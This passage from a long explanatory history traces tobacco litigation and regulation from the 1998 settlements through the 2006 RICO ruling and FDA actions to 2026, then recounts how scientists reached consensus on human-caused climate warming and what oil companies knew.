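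Some documents were less damaging than Minnesota hoped. In one memo, a Reynolds research director wrote that the company "invalidated" about 15 research reports a year for reasons such as misinterpreted data. But the Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* noted that nothing in court that day showed that any company had removed reports from its files. Daniel Donahue, a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds, later said that people in every industry "write down dumb things" and that the public should judge the companies by what they did. Hurt, who testified for Minnesota, replied that some of the documents came from company leaders. In 1974, for example, Reynolds's board had heard a marketing presentation that counted 14-year-olds as part of the "young adult" market.

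At the trial, Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, said he did not know whether anyone had ever died from smoking. The companies settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case went to the jury. They agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million, and to keep the documents open to the public. The companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). They had already settled with Mississippi, Florida and Texas.

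### The Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997 the tobacco companies offered a national deal worth more than $368 billion. In return they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, which only Congress could grant. Collins (1998), in *Tobacco*, reported that support for the deal collapsed once the Minnesota trial began. The Senate then drafted a more expensive bill that gave the companies less protection. The companies campaigned against the bill, and it failed in June 1998.

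The states and the companies went on to negotiate a narrower agreement that did not need Congress. On 23 November 1998 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. The companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. They also accepted limits on advertising:

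- no marketing aimed at people under 18, and no cartoons
- no cigarette advertisements on billboards or public transport
- no cigarette brand names on clothing or other merchandise
- fewer sponsorships of events, and no payments to have cigarettes appear in films

The full text, which R.J. Reynolds has published, also required the closure of the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had worked to cast doubt on the dangers of second-hand smoke. The companies could not re-create the council in any form or agree with one another to suppress research. They also could not misrepresent the health effects of smoking, though they could still take any position in court or before a legislature.

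They also had to put the documents from the states' lawsuits on public websites and keep them there until June 2010, except those they still claimed were privileged. The companies gave a new anti-smoking foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, $250 million over ten years and about $1.45 billion more for public education. The foundation later paid for a permanent archive at Glantz's university. *Open Doorway to Truth* (Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues, 2009) puts the total released through the settlements at about 70 million pages.

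The agreement settled the legal dispute only in part. The states gave up their claims, and the companies lost some of their main ways of contesting the science. But the companies denied all wrongdoing, in a clause reproduced in the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*. Individual smokers could still sue, and in 1999 the federal government brought its own fraud case.

### Criticism of the settlement

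Critics objected that smokers, not the companies, would pay for the settlement. Each company's share of the annual payment depends on how many cigarettes it sells, so the payment works like a tax. On the day of the signing, the largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack.

The agreement protects the companies that signed it from losing customers to cheaper rivals when they raise prices. If they lose more than two percentage points of the market, and economists find that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments fall by 3% for every further point. A loss of seven points would cut the payments by 15%. A state can avoid its share of the cut by enforcing a law that makes other manufacturers set aside money for each cigarette they sell, and all 46 states passed one. Small companies that signed within about three months paid nothing on sales up to roughly their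 existing level, but companies that joined later got no exemption. General Tobacco, which joined in 2004, could not keep up with the payments it owed on earlier sales and stopped production in 2010.

The states argued that companies outside the agreement would otherwise undercut the participating companies' prices and have no money to pay if a state later sued them. Cigarette wholesalers challenged the arrangement as an illegal cartel. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that their complaint described a restraint of trade, but ruled that antitrust law did not apply to an agreement the companies had made with state governments.

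Critics also feared that the states would come to depend on cigarette sales. The agreement barred the companies from lobbying for the money to go to purposes other than health or tobacco, but it let the states spend it on other things. Some sold their future payments to investors. Washington State sold 29.2% of its payments in 2002, according to its Tobacco Settlement Authority, and New York raised $4.2 billion for its general budget by doing so. In 2003 Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt if it had to post a $12 billion bond before appealing an Illinois judgment. More than thirty state attorneys general, whose states were counting on its payments, asked the court to reduce the bond.

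The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* reports that William Sorrell, a Vermont attorney general who helped negotiate the agreement, considered the fall in smoking its greatest benefit. Smoking among American high-school students fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement probably contributed by raising cigarette prices, which discourages teenagers in particular, but so did anti-smoking campaigns and taxes. Most states raised their cigarette taxes in the decade after the settlement, even though lower sales reduced the settlement payments they received.

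## 1999–2026: The fraud ruling, regulation and what ended doubt about smoking

The 1998 settlement ended the states' claims against the cigarette companies, but the federal government was not part of it. In September 1999 the US Justice Department sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had passed in 1970 mainly to fight organised crime. The law also allows civil cases, in which a judge can issue orders against a defendant but cannot send anyone to prison. The department had to prove that the companies had worked together as an "enterprise" and had run it through a pattern of crimes. It alleged mail and wire fraud, which means using the post, telephone or broadcasting to deceive people for money.

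### Judge Kessler's findings

Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, heard the case without a jury. The trial lasted nine months, and the nearly 14,000 exhibits included many internal documents. In August 2006 she ruled for the government in an opinion with more than 4,000 numbered findings. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief the Department of Justice later filed in the Supreme Court, summarises them. Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public about the harms of smoking and second-hand smoke for more than fifty years. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and adjusted nicotine to keep smokers addicted, and that they had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful despite knowing for decades that these did not meaningfully reduce risk.

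The companies had argued that nobody had shown their statements influenced smokers. But a senior Philip Morris executive had explained that calling the link between smoking and disease an open question would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The remark shows that the strategy was meant to keep people smoking, though it doesn't prove that the strategy worked.

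Fraud also requires intent, so Kessler had to decide whether the people who made the false statements knew they were false. She found that most of the statements came from chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research, and thought it absurd to suppose that such people did not know the results of their own companies' research. The companies objected that she had combined the knowledge of different employees to show what a company "knew". The appeals court shared their doubts about that method but did not need to rule on it, because there was enough evidence that senior executives themselves had known.

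In 2009 the appeals court upheld Judge Kessler's ruling on almost every point. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected their statements, but the court held that it does not protect deliberate fraud. They had also argued that the 1998 settlement made further fraud unlikely, but the court found that they had begun to evade the settlement almost as soon as they signed it. The companies' lawyer told the judges that his clients disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but were not challenging any of them. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This was the closest the tobacco dispute came to legal closure, because the companies could no longer appeal the findings, though they could still deny them in public.

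### Why the companies kept their profits

The government had originally sought both medical costs and past profits from the companies. Kessler dismissed the claims for medical costs in 2000. The government asked for $280 billion in profits, more than the companies had promised the states over 25 years. It attributed this sum to cigarettes sold between 1971 and 2001 to people who had become addicted before the age of 21, and it counted people as addicted if they smoked at least five cigarettes a day at that age.

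RICO allows judges to issue orders that "prevent and restrain" violations. An appeals court in New York had suggested that taking past profits could meet this test if the defendant was using them to continue the wrongdoing. Kessler allowed the claim to go forward on that basis, but the appeals court in Washington overruled her during the trial. Writing for two of the three judges, Sentelle (2005) held in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* that the law permits only forward-looking remedies, which excludes taking profits from past fraud.

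Kessler could therefore order the companies to change their conduct but not to pay for what they had done. She barred them from further fraud and from using terms such as "light" and "low tar". She also required them to keep their documents public, give the government marketing data and publish corrections.

### The corrective statements

The corrections covered five subjects: the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine, and second-hand smoke. The companies spent years appealing over the wording and placement. Kessler had wanted each statement to begin by saying that a court had found that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2015 the appeals court ruled that RICO did not allow this wording because it concerned past conduct. The published versions opened by saying only that a court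 had ordered the companies to make the statement.

The first corrective statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after the ruling. According to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements*, the companies had to buy full-page advertisements in at least 50 newspapers and run television spots five times a week for a year. They added statements to their websites and cigarette packs in 2018. The last remedy, signs in about 200,000 shops, resulted from a deal reached in 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*. The signs came down in June 2025.

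Many Americans missed the campaign. In *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues (2019) found that 40.6% of adults and 50.5% of smokers remembered seeing the statements in the first few months. By comparison, the government's Tips from Former Smokers campaign had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

A second survey, in 2019, asked whether smokers who had seen the statements were more likely to quit. Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, reported the following answers from about 600 smokers:

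| Messages seen | Seriously considering quitting within six months | Tried to quit in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| One type | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| Several types | 65.8% | 60.0% |

After adjustment for age, income and other differences, smokers who had seen several types of message had about 2.2 times the odds of intending to quit compared with smokers who had seen none (uncertainty range 1.1 to 4.3). There was no clear difference in actual attempts to quit. The survey can't show that the messages changed anyone's mind, because smokers who already wanted to quit may have paid more attention to them. It is also a poor test of whether the messages prompted attempts, since some attempts may have come before the smoker saw any message.

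### The WHO Framework Convention

Outside the United States, governments made more use of the companies' documents. In 2000 an expert committee appointed by the World Health Organization (WHO) used them to show that cigarette companies had tried for years to undermine the organisation's work on tobacco. WHO's member states were then negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty they adopted in 2003. It took effect in 2005, and more than 180 countries have joined. Members commit to measures such as tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, large warnings on packs and public education. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

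Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when regulation requires it, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships with the industry. Governments do not have to show that a company's study is wrong before they limit contact with its sponsor. The article therefore directly addresses the problem posed by the Council for Tobacco Research, much of whose research had been sound.

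The article is weak in practice because the treaty has no penalties and leaves each government to apply the article under its own laws. Some governments also sell cigarettes themselves. China has joined the treaty, and its state-owned monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker.

### The 2009 Act and American regulation in 2026

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the power to do so. Congress gave it that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The FDA may now set standards for cigarettes, including limits on nicotine, if they are "appropriate for the protection of the public health", but it may not ban cigarettes altogether. The act banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025, *Into the Ashtray*). It also ordered the FDA to require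 graphic warnings on packs.

The FDA has achieved little with these powers. FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, an article written in 2025 by a former director of the agency's tobacco policy office, says it had not put into force a single rule that would greatly reduce deaths from tobacco. Its main attempts have gone as follows:

- Graphic warnings: a court struck down the first version in 2012 on free-speech grounds. The FDA issued a second version in 2020, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court kept it on hold, as Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports. The FDA had replaced seven of the nine warnings that Congress wrote and ended up with eleven. Another judge had separately struck the rule down because the FDA had not released the raw data behind its studies, and the government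 is appealing (Mealey's, 2026).
- Menthol: the FDA proposed a ban in 2022. The Biden administration delayed it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.
- Nicotine: the FDA proposed a limit in January 2025, intended to make cigarettes less addictive, but has not issued a final rule.

American packs therefore still carry text warnings that Congress adopted in 1984.

The companies no longer need to dispute the science to resist a rule. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes a study of the 175,000 comments the FDA received on the menthol ban. About 97% were form letters opposing it, and nearly half of those used the same language as campaigns run by Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, or by Reynolds American. FDLI also notes that a Reynolds subsidiary gave $8.5 million to the main political fund supporting Donald Trump in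 the 2024 election. FDLI does not claim the money explains the administration's policy, which may stem as much from a general dislike of regulation.

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from tobacco control. The Trump administration closed the smoking office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and ended the Tips campaign. In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, and the Associated Press' *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026) called this a major policy shift. In late September the FDA (2026) said it intended to consider replacing its rule for reviewing new tobacco products. These decisions are harder to judge than the failure of the cigarette rules, because e-cigarettes may help adults stop smoking even as they attract teenagers to nicotine.

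The policy dispute over smoking has therefore not fully closed. Cigarette taxes, indoor smoking bans and the ban on broadcast advertising have survived many changes of government, but much of what the FDA has attempted since 2009 has not taken effect. The current arguments, however, are about the agency's authority, free speech and the best way to reduce harm, and nobody involved is disputing in court that smoking causes cancer.

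### When Americans accepted the link

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1954 whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. Moore, in *Nine of Ten Americans View Smoking as Harmful*, gives the full results to 1999, along with the share of adults who had smoked in the past week:

| Year | Smoking is a cause of lung cancer | It is not | No opinion | Smoked in the past week |
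|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 41% | 31% | 29% | 45% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 24% | 26% | 42% |
| 1969 | 70% | 11% | 18% | 40% |
| 1977 | 81% | 11% | 9% | 38% |
| 1981 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 35% |
| 1990 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 27% |
| 1999 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 23% |

In June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it, so ignorance of the claim was never the main obstacle. The share who believed it made no lasting gain between 1957 and 1960. It fell to 44% in 1958 and was back at 50% in 1960. This is what would be expected if the companies' campaign was working, but Fisher and other independent critics were also in the news during those years.

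Between 1960 and 1969 belief rose by 20 points. The Surgeon General's report and the first warning labels both came out in the middle of this period, and from 1967 broadcasters had to carry anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette commercials. Gallup did not ask the question in the years between, so its figures do not show how much each of these contributed. The results for 1969, 1971 and 1972 were within a point of each other, and belief had reached 81% by 1977. Americans therefore reached public closure on this question during the 1970s, about twenty years before the leaks of 1994.

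Agreeing that smoking is "one of the causes" of lung cancer is a weak test, however, because someone could agree and still think the risk was small, or that a "light" cigarette avoided most of it. Belief that smoking caused other diseases also lagged behind. In 1969, 60% of Americans thought smoking caused heart disease, and in 1999, 80% did.

Smokers were less clear about addiction. The share who called themselves addicted rose from 61% in 1990 to 70% in 1991 and was 72% in 1999, so most of the increase came before the company chiefs testified to Congress. Gallup interviewed only a couple of hundred smokers in 1999, and the change is not much larger than the possible error. That year, 77% of smokers still believed they could quit if they decided to. Yet 76% said they would like to quit and 65% had already made a serious effort, so many of them were probably too confident.

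### What reduced smoking

In official surveys, 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and about 25% in the early 1990s. The rate fell below 10% for the first time in 2024, according to *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026). *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 9.1% for 2025.

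Smoking declined much later than disbelief in its link with lung cancer. Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* finds no steady decline in Gallup's smoking figures until after 1972, by which time 70% of Americans already accepted the link. Some people may have quit while others started, keeping the total stable, but accepting the evidence was clearly not enough to make most smokers stop.

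Blizzard points out that the decline began soon after cigarette commercials left television and radio in 1971, and suggests that restrictions on marketing and on where people could smoke may have achieved more than education. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the free anti-smoking messages ended with the commercials. Airlines and states also began restricting smoking at about the same time. Public opinion seems to have helped make those restrictions possible. In government surveys, the share of adults who wanted smoking allowed in fewer places rose from 52% in 1964 to 70% in 1975.

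The evidence on price is stronger because economists can compare states that raised cigarette taxes at different times and by different amounts. They generally estimate that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%, and by more among young people. After the 1998 settlement, the largest companies added 45 cents to the price of a pack that had cost around $2, which would imply a fall in consumption of roughly 9%. Studies of workplaces that banned smoking have generally found that some employees quit and others smoked less, although employers who chose to ban smoking early may have had staff who were readier to stop.

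The "truth" campaign is the clearest case in which the companies' own conduct became a reason not to smoke. The foundation created by the settlement launched it in 2000 for teenagers and young adults. Most health campaigns had warned them about disease, but "truth" told them that the companies had deceived people. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a cigarette company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* summarises evaluations that found greater distrust of the industry and weaker intentions to smoke among those who saw the campaign. Distrust also accounted statistically for part of the link between seeing the campaign and not smoking. These results suggest that distrust discouraged smoking, though young people who don't smoke may also find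 it easier to dislike cigarette companies.

### What the leaks and lawsuits changed

The leaks and the lawsuits that followed cannot have persuaded most Americans that smoking causes lung cancer, because 94% already believed it in 1990. In 1999 the figure was 92%. Adults also didn't suddenly stop smoking when the documents came out. In Gallup's polls, 27% of adults in 1994 and 28% in 1998 said they had smoked in the past week.

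Opinion about who was responsible did shift. In September 1999, 55% of Americans mainly blamed smokers for their health problems, down from 64% in a poll earlier in the 1990s. The share who mainly blamed the companies rose from 25% to 30%, a change small enough to be chance. Even after five years of revelations, most people still held smokers responsible, but 51% supported the Justice Department's new lawsuit.

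The lawsuits' effect on smoking probably came later and less directly, through higher prices and the campaigns that the settlement paid for. Smoking fell by about two-fifths in the three decades before the early 1990s and by almost two-thirds in the three decades after. Taxes and indoor smoking bans also spread during the second period, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the settlement. Britain had no lawsuit or settlement on this scale, yet smoking there fell from about 45% of adults in the mid-1970s to roughly one in eight in the early 2020s, which suggests that a country could achieve most of the decline through taxes, advertising bans and other regulation.

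Litigation had its clearest effect on the companies themselves. Most of Philip Morris's customers had accepted for at least twenty years that smoking causes lung cancer, but the company did not acknowledge the overwhelming medical consensus on its website until October 1999, less than a month after the Justice Department sued.

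## 1965–2021: How scientists came to agree on human-caused warming

Researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Climate scientists cannot make such a comparison because there is only one Earth. Part of their claim is also about the future. Doctors in 1950 could count patients who were already ill, but when scientists first warned governments about carbon dioxide, any warming it had caused was still too small to distinguish from natural variation in temperature.

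Climate scientists did have the advantage of an early theory, so they knew what to look for decades before they could find it in the temperature records. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation (heat) that the ground gives off. Around 1900 the geologist T. C. Chamberlin and the chemist Svante Arrhenius independently proposed that changes in the amount of the gas could change the climate.

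### The warnings of 1965 and 1979

Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls a 23-page appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965) the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and four colleagues wrote the appendix. Measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole had shown that carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1.36% between 1958 and 1963, an increase equal to about half of what fossil fuels had released. Revelle's group could also trace the gas to fossil fuels, which have been buried for so long that they contain no radioactive carbon-14, because recent tree rings contained less carbon-14 than nineteenth-century rings.

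Revelle's group expected the air to hold about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 than in the nineteenth century. It calculated that this could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how much extra water vapour the warmer air held. The temperature record gave the theory little support at the time. The world had warmed by about 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940 and then cooled slightly by 1960, even though more than 40% of the carbon dioxide increase from fossil fuels came between 1940 and 1960. The group concluded that natural variation had at least partly hidden any effect. It thought the increase expected by 2000 might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate, but it could not yet predict their size. The only change it called almost certain was in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up.

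*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), written for the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. A doubling adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, which on its own would warm the surface by roughly 1°C. Most of the rest comes from water vapour, a greenhouse gas that increases as the air warms. The group looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as extra low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. Exxon's scientists were making similar projections within a few years.

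The group also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. This made the theory harder to test, because a lack of clear warming in 1979 was only weak evidence against it. It also made postponing action riskier. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

### How attribution works

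Scientists developed a two-step method to find out whether the warming had begun and what was causing it. The first step, detection, is showing that the climate has changed by more than chance variation would explain. The second, attribution, is identifying the cause. Because nobody can run a controlled experiment on the climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) sets two conditions for attribution. The observed change must match what the proposed causes should produce, and it must not match any physically plausible explanation that leaves out an important proposed cause.

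Researchers first use climate models to calculate the "fingerprint" of each possible cause, meaning the pattern of change it should produce across regions, seasons and heights. They then run the models for long periods with no outside influence to see how far temperatures drift by themselves. Finally they look for the mixture of fingerprints that best fits the observations:

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × aerosol pattern + c × natural pattern + chance variation

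Aerosols are tiny particles, many from burning coal and oil, that mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. The natural pattern combines the effects of the sun and volcanic eruptions. If a is clearly above zero, the greenhouse fingerprint is present, and if a is close to 1, its strength matches the theory. The researchers also check whether the other patterns alone could fit the observations. Because they can make c as large as they like, they can test the sun's role fairly even if the models underestimate its influence, as long as the models get its pattern right.

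Temperatures in the stratosphere help distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by the sun. A brighter sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere, and a dimmer sun would cool both. Carbon dioxide warms the surface but cools the stratosphere, where extra carbon dioxide sends more heat out to space. Revelle's group had already reported a calculation that 25% more carbon dioxide would cool the air at 40 kilometres by about 4°C. Scientists later found that the lower atmosphere was warming while the stratosphere was cooling, a combination that a change in sunlight would not produce.

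Stratospheric cooling alone doesn't show that greenhouse gases warmed the surface, because ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. The IPCC (2007) attributed the observed pattern of surface warming and stratospheric cooling to greenhouse gases and ozone loss together. People also caused most of the ozone loss. It can't explain the surface warming, because it would tend to cool the surface slightly. A long period without large volcanic eruptions could produce both changes, since an eruption cools the surface and warms the stratosphere for a few years. But the late twentieth century included several large eruptions, among them Mount Pinatubo in 1991.

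The fingerprints and the estimates of chance variation come from models, so a faulty model could corrupt both. Researchers check the models against thermometer records and against older temperatures reconstructed from evidence such as tree rings. By 2001 they had also found that the human influence would probably remain detectable even if the models had underestimated the variance of natural fluctuations by half.

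### From "balance of evidence" to "unequivocal"

Scientists write the IPCC's assessments, and governments then approve the summary line by line. Oil-exporting countries therefore have a say in the wording, which makes the firmness of the later conclusions more striking. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* compares all six reports, whose main statements on the cause of the warming were as follows:

| Report | Conclusion | Stated probability |
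|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far "could be largely due to this natural variability" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Most warming of the past half-century was "likely to have been due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations" | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most warming since mid-century was "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations" | Over 90% |
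| 2013 | Humans were "extremely likely" to have been the "dominant cause" of the warming since about 1950 | Over 95% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | None (a statement of fact) |

Albritton, Allen and colleagues (2001) describe these probabilities in *Summary for Policymakers* as estimates based on judgement. In 2007 the assessors lowered their stated confidence to allow for errors that the statistics might have missed. The percentages also refer to whether humans caused most of the warming, so a 10% doubt does not mean a 10% chance that carbon dioxide has no effect.

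In 1990 the IPCC was certain that emissions would warm the planet but unsure whether they had done so yet, because the warming of 0.3–0.6°C over the previous century was no larger than natural variation could produce. Its *Policymakers Summary* added that natural variation might equally have hidden a human effect larger than the observed warming. The citation measure dates scientific agreement to the early 1990s, which probably reflects agreement that emissions would cause warming more than agreement that the warming had already appeared.

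By 1995 researchers had added aerosols to their models and moved from comparing global averages to comparing patterns. The match between predicted and observed patterns was growing stronger over time, as it should if the human influence was increasing. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* called this evidence more convincing but said the signal was still emerging.

The main advance by 2001 was a direct test of whether natural causes could explain the warming. In simulations, the sun and volcanoes could account for some of the warming before 1950 but not for the warming afterwards. The remaining anomaly was in the lowest 8 kilometres of air, which the models predicted would warm at least as much as the surface. Since 1979 the surface had warmed by about 0.15°C per decade, but satellites and weather balloons showed only 0.05°C per decade in that layer of air. Albritton and colleagues acknowledged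 that they could not fully explain the difference. Researchers later found errors in the satellite and balloon data, and correcting them removed most of the discrepancy.

The 2007 report drew on simulations of individual continents, which reproduced the warming on six of them only when they included human influences. In 2013 the panel changed both the claim and its probability. Common Dreams' *Global Warming* (2013) points out that the 2007 sentence concerned only greenhouse gases, while the 2013 sentence covered all human influences, including aerosols, whose cooling offsets some of the warming. Including aerosols made the claim harder to support, but the panel was more confident of it than of the 2007 claim.

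Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) traces the panel's language from 1990, when it thought unequivocal detection was at least a decade away, to 2007, when it called the warming itself unequivocal. The panel also wrote in 2007 that unequivocal attribution to humans would strictly require a controlled experiment. Nobody has run one since, but in 2021 the panel called the human cause unequivocal too, so it evidently came to accept that other evidence could be strong enough. The 2021 report estimated that humans had caused about 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, essentially all of the observed rise.

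*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

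### Counting the scientists who agree

The IPCC's critics sometimes argued that its reports concealed disagreement among scientists. Several researchers tested this by counting published papers.

Naomi Oreskes made the first well-known count in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". She judged that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted the view that humans were causing the warming, and that none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

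John Cook and colleagues used a larger sample in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, with at least two people rating each one:

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 3,896 |
| Rejected it | 78 |
| Uncertain about it | 40 |
| Took no position | 7,930 |

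The well-known 97% figure is the 3,896 endorsements divided by the 4,014 abstracts that addressed the question. The volunteers came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, so their own views might have affected the ratings. To check for this, Cook's team asked scientists to rate their own papers. About 1,200 replied, only about one in seven of those contacted. Among the papers that they said took a position, 97% endorsed human-caused warming.

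The economist Richard Tol criticised the study in *Energy Policy* in 2014. He argued that the search terms had produced an unrepresentative sample, and that the volunteers who rated the abstracts had been inconsistent and perhaps tired. Pairs of volunteers had initially disagreed on about a third of the abstracts. Tol estimated how many errors remained after the volunteers resolved their disagreements, and calculated that correcting those errors would reduce the consensus to about 91%. He did not dispute that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming.

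Cook and his colleagues replied that Tol's correction required about 300 additional papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. The result is very sensitive to assumptions about errors because so many abstracts took no position. If 3% of those were actually rejections, there would be about 240 more rejections, three times as many as the volunteers found. Tol was right that the ratings were noisy, but he had no good evidence that the errors ran so heavily in one direction, and the scientists' ratings of their own papers suggest that they did not.

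A more serious limitation is that the study defined endorsement broadly. Only 64 of the 3,896 endorsing abstracts stated that humans had caused most of the warming. The others gave no amount or only implied that humans contributed. The study is therefore good evidence that few papers disputed a human role, but weaker evidence of how large scientists thought that role was. The IPCC's attribution work is much better evidence on that point.

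Mark Lynas and colleagues updated the count in *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (2021). They randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 papers published since 2012 and discarded 282 as irrelevant. Only four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. Counting all the others as part of the consensus gives 99.85%, but that includes papers that stated no position. Including them is reasonable if scientists rarely restate what their field takes for granted, but some may have stated no position because the question was irrelevant to them. Excluding these papers, as Cook had done, still gives a figure above 99%. Lynas's team then searched all 88,125 papers for terms popular with sceptics, such as "cosmic rays", and found 28 sceptical papers.

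### What remains open

Scientists agree on the cause of the warming, but much about its consequences is still uncertain. Climate sensitivity, the amount of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has been hard to estimate precisely. Charney's group put it at 1.5–4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC put it at 2–4.5°C in 2007 and 2.5–4°C in 2021. Clouds are the main difficulty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and small changes in them have large effects.

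Each doubling has about the same effect, so if S is the sensitivity, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is approximately

warming = S × log₂(new concentration / old concentration)

Carbon dioxide rose from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 410 in 2019. That increase would eventually cause about 1.4°C of warming if S is 2.5°C, and about 2.2°C if S is 4°C. The difference matters a great deal for policy, but the warming isn't negligible at any value in the range.

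Scientists are also less certain about regional changes. Charney's group could not predict them with confidence, and in 2007 the IPCC still found it difficult to attribute temperature changes at small scales, where natural variation is larger. With extreme events, an unusually severe drought prompts people to ask whether humans caused it, and singling it out for its severity makes it hard to calculate from the same records how unlikely it was. By 2021 the evidence was stronger for both regions and extremes, according to a passage of the IPCC report quoted in Down To Earth, but confidence still varies with the place and the kind of event.

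The cost of the damage is the least settled question, because it also depends on how well people adapt and how much weight they give to the future. Economists usually count future losses for less than present ones by applying an annual discount rate. At 2% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $138,000 today, compared with about $7,600 at 5%. So economists who agree on every temperature projection can still disagree widely about how much to spend on preventing the warming.

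## 1977–2015: What the oil companies knew and how they contested climate science

While climate scientists were working out whether people were warming the planet, the oil companies were following the research and doing some of it themselves. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's US trade association, hired the Stanford Research Institute to advise it on air pollution. According to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*, the Stanford scientists Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins told the API in a 1968 report that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot. They called it "the only air pollutant which has been proven to be of global importance". They thought existing research explained the build-up of the gas well enough, but that work on controlling emissions was missing.

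Most of this was already public, since Revelle's group had warned the US government three years earlier. But Robinson and Robbins were the industry's own consultants, so their warning was harder to dismiss. In 1972 an industry-staffed committee advising the federal government praised their work on other pollutants but relied on an older, more sceptical source for carbon dioxide.

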